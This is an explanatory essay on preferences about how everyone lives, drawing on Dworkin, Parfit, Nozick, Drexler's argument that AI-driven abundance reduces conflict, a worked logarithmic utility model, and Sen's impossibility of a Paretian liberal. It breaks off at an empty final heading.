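# Preferences about how everyone lives, and why abundance does not satisfy them

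## What is a preference about how everyone lives?

Suppose Daniel and Ruth are equally rich, each with more money than one person could spend. Daniel wants a good life, which for him means a house by the sea and time to enjoy it, and his money gets him most of that. Ruth likes her own life well enough, but she also wants nobody anywhere to eat animals. She can buy vegetarian food for herself, but billions of other people will still eat meat.

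Philosophers and economists have argued about wants like Ruth's for half a century, mostly because such wants are a problem for any theory that says a society should give people as much as possible of what they want. Many people hope that once advanced AI has made everyone rich, there will be little left to fight over. Whether they are right depends partly on how many people have wants like Ruth's.

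The usual terms, personal and external preference, come from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In a February 1976 essay on law school admissions in The New York Review of Books, Dworkin separated a person's wish to enjoy goods and opportunities from their wishes about who else should have them. Slightly more broadly, a personal preference is about what one gets or does oneself, and an external preference is about what other people get or do. A person can hold both about the same policy, as in Dworkin's example of a white applicant who favours segregated law schools because segregation improves his own chances and because he has contempt for black people. Dworkin drew the distinction because he wanted officials to ignore external preferences when adding up what citizens want.

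Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences*, instead call a preference external if its content entails that other people's preferences exist or do not exist, or that they are satisfied or frustrated. They call all other preferences personal. Ruth's wish that nobody eat animals would then be personal, because people in such a world might not want to eat them, so her wish does not strictly entail that anyone's preference is frustrated. Dworkin's definition depends on what other people get or do, so it correctly classifies her wish as external.

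Some wishes concern neither oneself nor other people. Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, called these impersonal preferences and imagined Charles, who hopes that no distinctive species will ever die out. Charles would much rather do without a useful dam than lose the snail darter, a small fish, but the dam is built anyway. He cares so little about anything else that only a vast sum of public money could make up for his disappointment, and then only because he could spend it on lobbying against further extinctions. Dworkin thought that equality did not require this payment. Charles's wish is about fish, but people build dams, so in practice he also has wishes about what people do. Most impersonal preferences likewise lead to wishes about other people's conduct once that conduct can defeat them.

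BLTC Research's *Preference*, a short dictionary entry, notes that critics have doubted whether personal and external preferences can be clearly separated. Dworkin himself gave a hard case, the white student who prefers white classmates. This seems to be a preference about the student's own company, but it often comes from contempt for others. A rough test is whether he would be content with a white class while every other school mixed its classes. If so, his preference is personal in what would satisfy it, however ugly its source. Dworkin worried about the source, but what would satisfy the preference matters more for the question of what wealth can and cannot buy.

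### Sorting external preferences

External preferences may be kind, hostile, or, as Fehige and Wessels allow, a mixture. Dworkin's essay in The New York Review of Books gives an example of a hostile preference, in which healthy citizens want scarce medicine to go to a white patient ahead of a black patient who needs it more. It also gives an example of a kind one, in which people who never swim want the town to build a pool because they admire athletes. A preference that is kind to one group can still harm another. In the 1981 article, Dworkin imagines a society in which many people feel special sympathy for orphans. If the government counts that sympathy when it divides resources, orphans get more than equal treatment would give them, and others, including disabled people, get less.

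External preferences also differ in how far they reach. A father's wish that his daughter marry well concerns one person, and a villager's wish that the neighbours keep their hedges trimmed concerns a street. Ruth would give the same answer about the next century, or about settlers on another planet, as she does about her own town. Her wish is a universe-wide preference, which is an external preference with no limit of place or time.

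External preferences also differ in whether they concern other people's welfare or their conduct. Someone who wants everybody to be happy need not care how they achieve it, but someone who wants everybody to keep the Sabbath may still want this even if people would be happier working. Allies can disagree on this point without noticing. Ruth might object to eating animals only because animals suffer, in which case meat grown from cells could satisfy her. Or she might think that eating flesh is wrong in itself, and then she would object to this meat too.

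Preferences about conduct include those called nosy or "meddlesome", which are external preferences about matters usually thought to be another person's own business, such as what an adult reads in bed. The economist Amartya Sen used them to prove that respect for private choice can conflict with unanimous wishes. Nosy preferences need not be hostile. A missionary who wants every human being to adopt the true faith for their own good has a preference that is kind, universe-wide and extremely nosy. A family feud, by contrast, is hostile and local, and each family may care only that the other suffers.

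Having external preferences is not a vice. One reader of the 1976 essay took Dworkin to mean that decent people should avoid having them. Dworkin denied this in The New York Review of Books that July, writing that nobody could be a liberal without holding some. A person who wants everyone to be free to choose their own way of life has a preference about how everyone lives, and it may well be impossible to satisfy both her preference and the missionary's.

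### The want for rank

Wanting to be ahead of other people also involves them, but it is a different kind of preference. A man who wants the largest house in his street is content with ten rooms if his neighbours have eight, but miserable with twenty if someone builds twenty-five. He cares how his house compares with theirs, and would be just as pleased if their houses shrank as if his grew. Ruth's wish involves no such comparison, so doubling her wealth or halving everyone else's would bring it closer only by giving her more influence over what others do.

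One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the preference still makes sense without the person who holds it. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that one of his strongest desires was for Venice never to be destroyed, even centuries after his death. The house owner's wish makes no sense once he leaves the street, because he no longer has a house there to compare with the others. The two also differ in how many people can have what they want. Only one owner can have the largest house, but if a million people shared Ruth's wish and it came true, they would all get what they wanted.

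Malice can look like a desire for rank. A man who wants his neighbour to be poor may only want to be the richer of the two, in which case a rise in his own income would satisfy him. If he is already far richer and still wants his neighbour ruined, he has a hostile external preference, which no rise in his income will satisfy.

### Facts and beliefs

An external preference is satisfied when the world is the way the person wants it to be. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him her life's ambitions and how she rates her chances. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, although he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will soon fade. Parfit contrasts this with wanting to swim when the moon rises, which a person may want only on condition that he still feels like swimming then. Parfit's wish for the stranger's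 success has no such condition. If she succeeds ten years later, when he has forgotten her, his wish is satisfied even if he never hears about it or gets any pleasure from it.

Parfit told the story to ask whether people have reason to fulfil desires they no longer have. It also shows why a pill that stopped Ruth caring about animals would not be a solution. The pill would remove her preference without satisfying it, and she has good reason to refuse it today. Parfit asked himself much the same question about Venice, and answered that he would want it saved even if he later stopped caring about it.

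Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, describes a tank in which neuropsychologists stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks her experiences from a large library, two years' worth at a time, and once inside she does not know that she is in a tank. Suppose Ruth chooses a programme in which the last slaughterhouse closes and every restaurant changes its menu. The machine gives her everything she wanted if that was only the feeling of living in a world that treats animals rightly. But if she wanted the world to be that way, the machine cannot satisfy her any more than the pill can, because people outside the tank are still eating meat.

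Nozick thought that most people care about more than the feeling. In a later version, from 1989, he describes a man whose friends only pretend to admire his work and whose apparently loving children detest him. The man never finds out and is happy. But Nozick wrote that the man does not merely want to take pleasure in these things; "he wants them to be so." Nozick also considered putting everyone into the tank together, with each person experiencing a matching part of the same illusion. He found that less objectionable, but still objectionable.

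That version has an odd consequence for Ruth. If every human being floats in a tank, then presumably nobody is eating animals, and her wish has come true. It has come true because of where the bodies are, though, and not because of what she believes; it would be just as true if she alone stood outside and knew nothing about it. (If she wants people to spare animals by choice, the tanks fail her after all.)

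Nozick also imagines a result machine, which produces in the world any result that its user would have produced. He found it disturbing because it would live people's lives for them. But it would be ideal for Ruth's wish about animals. If she used it and still felt cheated, that would show that she also had a personal preference to be one of the people who brought the change about. Parfit separates the same two desires in his example of a supporter who pays into a fund for Venice for fifty years. The supporter wants the city to be saved, and he wants to be one of the people who save it.

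All this rests on readers' reactions to invented cases, and Nozick allowed that some readers would plug in. But the point about Ruth requires only that some people care about how things really are. People who leave money in their wills to causes whose success they will not live to see are good evidence that some do.

### Whether the holder benefits

Philosophers disagree about whether Ruth would be better off if she got her wish. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* sets out the desire-fulfilment theory of well-being, according to which getting what you want is good for you in itself, and the more strongly you want it, the more you benefit. Without restrictions, the theory implies that Ruth's life improves each time a stranger on another continent gives up meat, even if she never hears of it.

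Parfit found this incredible. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to the same book, Parfit (1984) describes a second stranger, who has a disease that people believe to be fatal. Parfit strongly wants this stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit knowing. He argued that the recovery could not plausibly have made his own life go better, and that the unrestricted theory should therefore be rejected. He contrasted it with what he called the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. Suppose an exile can get no news of his children. On this theory, if an avalanche kills one of them, the exile's life is no worse, however much he wanted the child to live. But if the children's lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, his life is worse, because he wanted to be a successful parent and was not. By the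 same reasoning, Ruth would lose something if she campaigned against meat for forty years and failed, but not if she had only wished.

Some philosophers defend the unrestricted theory. One objection to it is that if people always benefit from getting what they want, nobody can sacrifice their own good for something else. Heathwood, in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, replies that even the simplest unrestricted theory allows for self-sacrifice if it is stated properly. Mariqueo-Russell, in a dissertation at Birkbeck, defends an unrestricted theory against arguments that it leads to absurd conclusions. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends a middle position, on which a satisfied desire benefits a person only if she is aware that it has been satisfied. On this view, Ruth would benefit from a meatless world only if she knew about it.

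None of this affects what Ruth will do. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well‐being?*, distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that only genuine attraction matters to welfare. What a person will work or fight for depends on the disposition to act. People also knowingly give up some of their own good for knowledge or for other people; Heathwood borrows the philosopher Robert Adams's term for such desires, "idealistic". Suppose Parfit convinced Ruth that a world without meat would do her no good. She would have learned nothing about animals, and she would carry on campaigning. The dispute matters more to whoever must decide what society owes her if she loses, as with Charles and his fish.

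### Three terms from economics

Economists can describe Ruth's behaviour without settling that dispute, because they can use utility, a number for how highly a person ranks an outcome. If Daniel gives a week in the mountains a 6 and a week at the sea a 4, he prefers the mountains. A person's utility can depend on more than her own possessions or feelings, so Ruth's can go up or down with what strangers have for dinner.

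Diminishing marginal utility means that each additional unit of something adds less utility than the one before. Daniel's first winter coat keeps him warm. A second is useful while the first one dries, but a tenth goes unworn. Money usually works the same way. An extra thousand dollars means a great deal to someone who has one thousand and hardly anything to someone who has ten million.

A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off by their own preferences. For example, two neighbours swap a concert ticket for a football ticket, each prefers the ticket he now has, and nobody else minds. "Better off" here means only that a person gets more of what she prefers, which on Parfit's view may do nothing for her welfare. In this sense, an exchange can also make people better or worse off when they have no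 part in it. When Daniel buys a steak, he prefers the steak to the money and the butcher prefers the money, so the sale is a Pareto improvement if only the two of them are considered. But Ruth, on the other side of the world, would prefer that the sale had not happened. If her preference counts, the sale has made her worse off and is not a Pareto improvement.

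## Why does a larger share not satisfy such a preference?

If one change made almost everyone far richer, people would have much less reason to fight over resources. In his London talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2018) argued that AI could bring about such a change. He expected AI to automate nearly every human task, including AI research, and the world's productive capacity to grow enormously. The rich could then stay ahead of the poor without anybody going short. In his example, the billionaires build starships and the poorest people on Earth have only orbital spacecraft. He called outcomes in which everyone gains a great deal "Paretotopian".

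Daniel would be delighted. Whether Ruth would be depends on what people eat on the spacecraft.

### The arithmetic of abundance

Suppose two parties each have 50 units of resources. While the total is fixed, one can gain only what the other loses. If the total grows by half, to 150, and one party seizes 90% of it, the other is left with 15, much less than before. But if the total grows a thousandfold, to 100,000, and one party seizes 90%, the other still gets 10,000, two hundred times what it had.

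Drexler (2024), in an article also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, measures the value of such amounts with a logarithm, a common way to represent diminishing marginal utility. A party's utility is ln c, the natural logarithm of its wealth c. Utility rises by the same amount every time wealth doubles, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

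He shows the consequences in diagrams, but they can also be calculated. A party that keeps its half through a thousandfold expansion has a thousand times as much as before, so its utility rises by ln 1000, or about 6.9. If it takes 90% instead, it has 1.8 times as much as half would give it, which adds only ln 1.8, or about 0.59. Keeping half therefore provides about 92% of the utility gain from taking 90%.

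On a logarithmic scale, however, the extra 0.59 does not depend on growth, because moving from 50% to 90% multiplies a party's wealth by 1.8 whether the total is 100 units or 100,000. Growth does change how much a party risks by trying. In his talk, Drexler said that "greed brings risk" because grabbing creates conflict, and concluded that anyone who allows for this risk should expect to lose by trying to take everything.

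Suppose that a failed grab ruins the expansion and leaves the party as rich as it was at the start. With a thousandfold expansion, keeping half is worth 6.91 for certain and a successful grab is worth 7.50, so the party should try only if its chance of failing is below about 8%. Few wars can have offered odds that good. If the total grew by only half, the two figures would be 0.41 and 0.99, and the party should try if its chance of failing was below about 59%.

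Drexler does not think the logarithm describes how people feel about money. In a footnote, he imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year for personal consumption. On the logarithmic scale, the difference between $100 million and $200 million a year should matter to this person as much as the difference between $100,000 and $200,000. Most people would care far more about doubling what they have now. The formula therefore overstates how much the second hundred million is worth fighting for, which strengthens his argument.

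His other reservations are harder to use in support of his argument. He expects growth to soften the desire for rank only "to some degree", and he writes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". He also grants that war has acquired causes of its own, such as religion, ethnicity and grievance, and that the effects of competition for resources would persist even if the competition disappeared. Some people want power over others for its own sake, and Ruth, who would want it only to stop people eating animals, might pursue it just as hard.

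### Adding Ruth's wish to the formula

The formula ln c contains nothing except a party's own wealth. The extension below is only an illustration, which neither Drexler nor the other authors discussed here proposed, and its numbers are invented. Let Ruth's utility be

ln c + θz

where c is her wealth and z is how far the common state, meaning the way the world as a whole goes, matches her wish. At z = 0 people everywhere eat as much meat as they like, and at z = 1 nobody eats any. The number θ (theta) is how much she cares. If θ were 0, she would be just like Daniel.

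How much would she pay to move the world from z = 0 to z = 1? If she pays nothing, her utility is ln c. If she pays an amount p and gets her wish, it is ln(c − p) + θ. The most she would pay is the amount that makes the two equal:

ln(c − p) + θ = ln c

c − p = ce^(−θ)

p = c(1 − e^(−θ))

If θ is 0.5, the part in brackets is about 0.39, so Ruth would pay up to about 39% of whatever she has. That is about $39,000 if she has $100,000, and about $39 million if she has $100 million.

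As people get richer, they will spend more to satisfy such a preference, because of the same diminishing marginal utility that makes abundance seem likely to reduce conflict. When Ruth is a thousand times richer, each dollar matters to her a thousandth as much, but a world without meat matters to her as much as before. She will therefore pay a thousand times as many dollars for it.

As Ruth gets richer, she would also need a larger payment to accept a world that still eats meat. Suppose the world is about to give up meat, and somebody offers her money to accept that it will carry on as before. By the same algebra, she would want at least c(e^θ − 1), which at θ = 0.5 is about 65% of her wealth. That is $65,000 if she has $100,000 and $65 million if she has $100 million, so a payment that would have been enough before the expansion would be far too small afterwards.

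Suppose Ruth is one of only two parties and owns half of everything. At most, she could gain the other half, which would double her wealth and add ln 2, or about 0.69. If θ is greater than that, owning everything would not make up for a world that goes against her preference, however large the total has grown. With more parties, each would start with a smaller share and have more room to gain, so θ would have to be higher for this to hold. If θ is lower, the money would compensate Ruth without satisfying her preference, just as Dworkin's Charles might accept a vast sum for the loss of his fish without getting the fish back.

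Ruth could spend her money on lobbying, as Charles planned to. A larger share helps her if she can use it to change what other people do, but how much it helps depends on how they respond, and they have become richer too.

### One world for everyone

Ruth and Daniel can each take half of the wealth, but they cannot divide the common state, because there is only one and everybody lives in it. In this respect it is like what economists call a public good, such as national defence, which nobody can be prevented from enjoying and which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. The economist Martin Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, points out that nearly everyone wants more of a public good and less of a public bad, such as pollution. But the common state is a "gob", the word he invented for something that is good for some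 people and bad for others, because Ruth and people who disagree with her want it to be different.

Weitzman's example is a sunshade of reflective particles in the stratosphere, which would cool the whole planet. Some countries suffer badly from the heat and want a thick one, while others fear the side effects and want none. In his model, each nation has a favourite thickness, and its citizens lose more the further the actual thickness is from it. But the planet can have only one thickness at a time. The sunshade would cost perhaps eight billion dollars a year, so a country with a medium-sized economy could put it up alone, and other countries would find it difficult to reverse. If no international body stops them, the nation that wants the thickest sunshade gets it, and all the others have to live with a thicker one than they want.

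He calls this a free-driver problem, in contrast to the free-rider problem, in which everyone hopes someone else will pay. Wealth should reduce free riding, because people give up less when they pay their share. But it could make free driving worse, because more parties in a richer world can afford to set the level for everybody. Meat differs from the sunshade, at least so far, because no country could end meat eating everywhere by itself.

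Ruth's real opponent is someone who also has a preference about how everyone lives. Leo, a cattle farmer, believes that raising and eating animals is part of any proper human life, and he wants people everywhere to go on doing it. If he cares as much as Ruth, his utility is ln c + θ(1 − z). The parts of their utilities that depend on z always add up to θ, so any change in z towards Ruth's wish takes as much utility from Leo as it gives to her.

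This is a zero-sum game, like dividing a fixed stock of resources between two parties, except that growth does not help. Total wealth can rise from 100 units to 100,000, but z still runs from 0 to 1. Ruth and Leo would each spend up to 39% of their wealth to have the world entirely their way rather than entirely the other's. If they spend equal amounts on rival campaigns, the world may well stay as it was.

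Daniel is a much easier opponent because he likes steak but does not care whether anyone else eats it or where his own comes from. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) describe how wealth could settle this kind of disagreement. They imagine a planner who cares mostly about giving people the meat they want, and a little about animals. While the country is poor, the planner allows factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. As the country gets richer, the planner eventually discourages it. If the country becomes rich enough, any concern for animals, however slight, may be enough for the planner to do so. They add in a footnote that good enough meat substitutes should remove the conflict.

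Bostrom and colleagues generalise this into a hope that, in a very rich world, even weakly supported values will get the tiny fraction of resources needed to satisfy them. Another of their examples is a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for every human being, which would take 5% of world output if the economy were 50 to 75 times larger than it was in 2017. But the hope is limited to values that face "no direct opposition" and compete with stronger ones only for resources. Ruth's wish meets this condition if everyone else is like Daniel, but not if many people are like Leo. In the first case, growth could give her the world she wants with a small share of resources, even though her preference is external and universe-wide.

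So external preferences create a difficulty for the argument from abundance when people want the common state to go in opposite directions. Nearly everyone shares some external preferences, such as the wish that no child should starve, and these do not defeat the argument. The result is a moral public good, which many people want to exist whoever pays for it.

### What Ruth has to lose

Even with Leo in the world, Ruth may not fight. If the expansion goes peacefully, she too becomes a thousand times richer. On the logarithmic scale this is worth 6.9 to her, while her wish is worth only θ = 0.5. Suppose she must choose between accepting a world full of meat and starting a fight. If she wins, she gets her wish and keeps her new wealth. If she loses, the expansion fails and she gets neither. She should fight only if her chance of losing is below θ/(θ + 6.9), or about 7%. If the world were going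 to grow by only half, the threshold would be 55%.

Abundance therefore calms Ruth about as much as it calms a greedy party. An even chance of winning would tempt her only if θ reached 6.9, meaning she cared about strangers' dinners as much as about becoming a thousand times richer. People who are willing to die for a faith presumably care about something that much, but the formula doesn't show how many such people there are.

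These odds depend heavily on the assumption that personal utility is logarithmic, and so never stops rising. Drexler's footnote suggests that people's real feelings about money level off sooner. He can use this to argue that greed is a poor reason for war, because an extra hundred million would add little to a person's utility. But for the same reason, the extra money would do little to persuade someone to keep the peace if that meant giving up something they cared about.

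Replacing ln c with −100,000/c shows how much difference this makes. The new curve is as steep as the logarithm at a wealth of $100,000 and flatter above that. Doubling $100,000 adds 0.5 to utility, while doubling $100 million adds only 0.0005. Someone who starts with $100,000 can never gain more than 1, however rich she becomes. If θ is still 0.5, Ruth will pay a third of her wealth for her wish when she has $100,000, and all but about $200,000 when she has $100 million. She should now fight if her chance of losing is below a third, whereas on the logarithmic scale it had to be below 7%.

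The contrast between the two kinds of preference is sharpest in people whose personal wants are satiable and already nearly met. A billionaire or a head of state may be in this position today. A thousandfold expansion would add little to such a person's own life, so if losing a fight only returned them to their present comforts, they would have almost nothing personal to lose by starting one. But the risk of dying in the fight could deter even someone who no longer cares about money.

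The illustration also assumes that θ stays the same as people get richer. It might fall if they lose interest in how others live, or rise if they give moral values more weight.

### Wants without a limit

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, considers a related formula in an essay written with Fin Moorhouse. They ask whether people who become millions of times richer will spend most of their money on doing good. They represent a person's utility as

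U(x, y) = f(x) + y

where x stands for self-interested goods and y for altruistic ones. The function f is strictly concave, so self-interested goods have diminishing marginal utility, but each further unit of y adds as much as the last. Economists call a function of this shape quasilinear, because it is linear in only one of its parts.

Suppose, for example, that x and y are in dollars and f(x) is one million times ln x. An extra dollar a person spends on herself then adds 1,000,000/x, which is more than 1 until x reaches a million and less than 1 afterwards. An extra dollar given away always adds exactly 1. So she gives nothing away until she has a million dollars, and then gives away every further dollar. With $100 million, she keeps $1 million and gives away the other 99%. If someone's wish to do good is linear and her other wants are not, she will give away almost everything once she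 is rich enough, even if that wish is very weak.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the largest share of a vast fortune will go to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly, but they warn that these may not be altruistic. Someone might value two thousand years of bliss twice as much as one thousand, or want two thousand blissful copies of himself. Someone else might collect galaxies, or want more and more shrines to her own image while knowing they do nobody else any good. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which is around 6% of the income that a 5% return on their wealth would bring, though perhaps 20 to 50% of what they spend. They take this as weak evidence that much greater wealth would not make people spend a much larger fraction on others.

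The galaxy collector is an example of how a want can be insatiable without being external. The two properties are easy to confuse because either can undermine the argument from abundance. If utility is linear in resources, half of the enlarged total gives the collector only about 56% as much utility as nine tenths would, compared with 92% on the logarithmic scale. He may therefore be willing to run large risks for the rest. But a larger share is what he wants, and he can enjoy the galaxies he owns whatever other people eat, believe or do in theirs.

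Ruth's wish is the reverse, external but not insatiable. Once everyone has given up meat, her wish is satisfied and further resources add nothing. She might need only a modest sum to achieve this if nobody stood in her way, but without other people's cooperation she might fail however much money she had.

A preference can also have both properties. Someone might want as many happy beings as possible to exist, anywhere in the universe, and value each additional one as much as the last. He can use a larger share, because he can fill it with happy beings. But if he owns a thousandth of the universe and everyone else leaves theirs empty, he has a thousandth of what he wanted. He also has a reason to care what the collector does with the galaxies he owns, while the collector has reason to care about him only as a rival buyer.

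The timing of a settlement may also matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider people dividing up the future by Nash bargaining, a standard rule for picking the division that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. People with quasilinear utility who bargained today might get most of what they want from ordinary comforts. If they waited until they were very rich, they would already have those comforts, and their remaining wants would be linear and much harder to satisfy.

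Waiting could make Ruth harder to bargain with too, even though her wish is not linear. On the flatter curve, with θ at 0.5, she would give up a world without meat for another $100,000 if she already had $100,000. Once she had more than $200,000, no amount would persuade her.

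## Can a society respect both private choice and unanimous wishes?

Ruth and Leo cause each other trouble because they want opposite things, but external preferences can also cause trouble where people agree. In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that no society can guarantee both that its members decide a few private matters for themselves and that it follows every wish they all share.

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) shows that even a rule of unanimity can conflict with private choice. Sen started from the common complaint that majority voting is illiberal. If you want pink walls in your bedroom, and nothing else in the world would change, your neighbours should not be able to vote for white ones. A rule of unanimity looks much safer, because nobody can outvote you if nothing happens without your agreement.

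### The theorem

The theorem is about social states. Each of these is a complete description of the world, down to the colour of everyone's walls, and each person ranks all of them. The task is to find a rule that turns these individual rankings into a preference for society as a whole. Sen required only that any finite list of states should contain a best one, meaning a state at least as good for society as every other state on the list. He then set three conditions:

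- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule has to work whatever rankings people have, including foolish or unpleasant ones.
- *The weak Pareto principle.* If everyone prefers x to y, society must prefer x to y.
- *Minimal liberalism.* At least two people each decide one pair of states. If a person's pair is x and y, society must prefer x when that person prefers x, and y when that person prefers y.

No rule can meet all three.

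The Pareto principle is weak here because it applies only when everyone strictly prefers the same one of two options. Geist (2009), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, a lecture named after Sen's article, points out that minimal liberalism also requires very little. It might let you choose your wall colour only while everything else stays the same. The condition has to cover two people because a dictatorship would satisfy it if it covered only one.

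### One book and two readers

Sen's example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, whom later writers call Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads the book, or Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would like nobody to read it. If somebody must, he would rather it were himself, because he is afraid of how Lewd might behave afterwards, as Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, tells the story. Lewd would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy it even more if Prude had to read it. From best to worst, their rankings are:

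- Prude: nobody reads, Prude reads, Lewd reads
- Lewd: Prude reads, Lewd reads, nobody reads

Most people think adults should decide for themselves what they read. On this view, Lewd decides between "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads", and Prude decides between "Prude reads" and "nobody reads".

Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the weak Pareto principle society must prefer it too. Lewd would rather read the book than leave it unread, so by his right society must prefer "Lewd reads" to "nobody reads". Prude would rather leave it unread than read it, so by his right society must prefer "nobody reads" to "Prude reads". These three preferences form a cycle, so every state is ranked below another and none is best.

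If society gives the book to Prude, it overrides his decision not to read it. If it throws the book away, it overrides Lewd's decision to read it. If it gives the book to Lewd, both men would rather it had gone to Prude.

Even if society simply picked a state instead of looking for a best one, it would still have to override a right or a unanimous preference. Geist restates the conditions so that they apply to what society picks from the whole list of states, and they still cannot all be met.

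The cycle disappears if each man cares only about his own reading. Prude then does not want to read the book and does not mind whether Lewd reads it. Lewd wants to read it and does not mind whether Prude does. Both prefer "Lewd reads" to "Prude reads", so unanimity and the two rights all allow Lewd to read it.

The cycle returns only if both people are nosy and each cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself. If Prude still minds what Lewd reads, but Lewd cares only about his own reading, they disagree about which of them should have the book. The Pareto principle then does not apply, so Lewd reads it and Prude is unhappy.

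The book case is also part of the general proof. The rule has to work for every set of rankings, so the proof needs only one set for which it fails. If two people decide the same pair of states, they can want opposite things. If their pairs have one state in common, as Prude's and Lewd's do, rankings like theirs produce a cycle. For pairs with no state in common, Suzumura gives an example from the mathematician Julian Blau. Anna decides between x and y, and Ben decides between z and w. From best to worst, Anna's ranking is w, x, y, z and Ben's is y, z, w, x. Both prefer w to x and y to z. Anna's right puts x above y, and Ben's puts z above w. So w beats x, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats w.

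### A second copy

A second copy of the book would not remove the conflict. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out that the two men's choices in the original example are not independent, because at most one of them can read the book. Suppose instead that there are two copies, so both men can read it. Presumably Lewd would like that outcome best and Prude would like it least. The table shows how they rank the four possibilities.

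| | Lewd reads | Lewd does not read |
|---|---|---|
| **Prude reads** | Prude's 4th choice, Lewd's 1st | Prude's 2nd choice, Lewd's 2nd |
| **Prude does not read** | Prude's 3rd choice, Lewd's 3rd | Prude's 1st choice, Lewd's 4th |

Prude prefers not to read whatever Lewd does, and Lewd prefers to read whatever Prude does. If each does as he likes, Lewd reads alone. Both rank that outcome third, and both would prefer Prude to read alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by making a particular choice whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had chosen differently.

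The cycle also remains. Lewd reading alone still beats nobody reading, which beats Prude reading alone, which beats Lewd reading alone. Lewd reading alone also beats the new possibility, that both read, because Prude has a right to put his copy down. More copies would not remove the cycle, because Prude objects to Lewd reading the book, not to a shortage of copies.

### When rights conflict with each other

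Sen gave each person only one pair of states to decide. But if Anna may choose her shirt when Ben wears white, she should also be able to choose it when he wears blue. A fuller right would let her decide every pair of states that differ only in her private affairs. In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that such rights can conflict with one another even without the Pareto principle.

Geist gives rankings that show how. Anna wants to match Ben, ideally with both in white. Ben wants to differ from Anna, ideally with himself in white and her in blue. If both wear white, Ben would rather switch to blue, so his right rules out that combination. If Anna wears white and Ben wears blue, Anna would rather switch to blue, so her right rules that out too. If both wear blue, Ben would rather switch to white. If Anna wears blue and Ben wears white, Anna would rather switch to white. Their rights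 therefore rule out all four combinations.

Neither needs to be nosy. Anna may only care how her shirt looks next to Ben's, much as the man in the first section cared how his house compared with his neighbours'.

Suzumura explains that rights conflict by themselves if the pairs that different people decide form a loop, as the shirts do. Gibbard and the economist Michael Farrell showed that a society can always respect everyone's rights if there is no such loop. The case with one book has no loop, so the conflict arises only when the Pareto principle is added.

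Gibbard also considered a weaker right, which protects a choice only if the person prefers it whatever everyone else does. Anna's wish to match Ben does not qualify. Rights of this kind never conflict with each other, but they can still conflict with unanimity. In his example, Mr A prefers white bedroom walls whatever Mr B has, but cares even more that Mr B should have white walls too. Mr B feels the same way about yellow. If each chooses for himself, A gets white and B gets yellow. But both would prefer A to have yellow and B to have white, because each cares more about the other's walls than his own.

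### Taking options off the list

Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that Sen had misunderstood what rights do. On his view, a right lets its holder settle some features of the world, and society can choose only among the states that remain. The right does not help to rank social states. Once Prude has decided not to read the book, "Prude reads" is no longer available. Once Lewd has decided to read it, "nobody reads" is ruled out too. Only "Lewd reads" is left, so there is nothing to rank and no cycle.

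Nozick's approach is much closer to how liberal countries work, since they don't collect people's rankings of who should read which novel. But it does not refute the theorem. Lewd reads the book, and both men would still rather that Prude had read it. Nozick gives rights priority over unanimous preferences about outcomes, so he has given up the Pareto principle as a general rule. The theorem shows that he has to choose between the two, and this may well be the right choice.

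### Making a deal

If both men want Prude to read the book, perhaps they should arrange it themselves. Gibbard proposed letting people give up their rights when using them would do them no good. If there is only one copy and Prude refuses to read it, Lewd takes the book, which is the result Prude likes least. Geist notes that Prude does better by waiving his right and reading it himself.

Suzumura finds this kind of solution hard to accept in the case of the bedroom walls. By Gibbard's reasoning, A and B would both waive their rights, and each would end up with walls of a colour he dislikes, whatever colour the other's walls are. Gibbard could appeal to a long libertarian tradition in which a person may bargain away his rights as he sees fit.

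A second copy of the book makes waiving rights harder. If only Prude waives his right, Lewd can still read the other copy, and both men reading is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude will therefore want Lewd to waive his right too, so they need a contract in which Prude reads and Lewd abstains.

In *Lewd and Prude*, a blog post about the philosopher G. A. Cohen's version of the story, Holbo (2009) sees nothing illiberal in such a contract. Two people have used their freedom to make an odd agreement, and a society can be liberal even if people use their freedom badly.

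After they sign, each man would gain by cheating whatever the other does, since this is a prisoner's dilemma. Lewd could buy another copy the following week, and Prude could turn the pages without reading them. In the comments under Holbo's post, a reader called dsquared argued that the dispute is therefore about what a liberal state should enforce. If Lewd picked up the book again, he said, the state would have to make him pay a penalty and imprison him if he refused. Holbo replied that believers in free contract already accept that states will enforce some stupid agreements, and that a state can refuse to enforce extreme ones, such as a contract to become a slave. Another reader, Rich Puchalsky, thought the story made sense only as an agreement between friends, since no liberal state would enforce such a contract.

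Friends who expect to deal with each other for years might well keep their word without a court. Strangers are less likely to, and a court enforcing their agreement would have to find out what they read in private.

The contract reply also works only if the two men have made the deal. Suppose an official notices that both would prefer Prude to read the book, and so orders him to. Neither man has promised anything, and Prude may have good reasons for not making promises to Lewd. A rule that obeys the Pareto principle would still have to give the same result as the official's order, because it depends on what people prefer and not on what they have agreed to.

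### Rights as permitted actions

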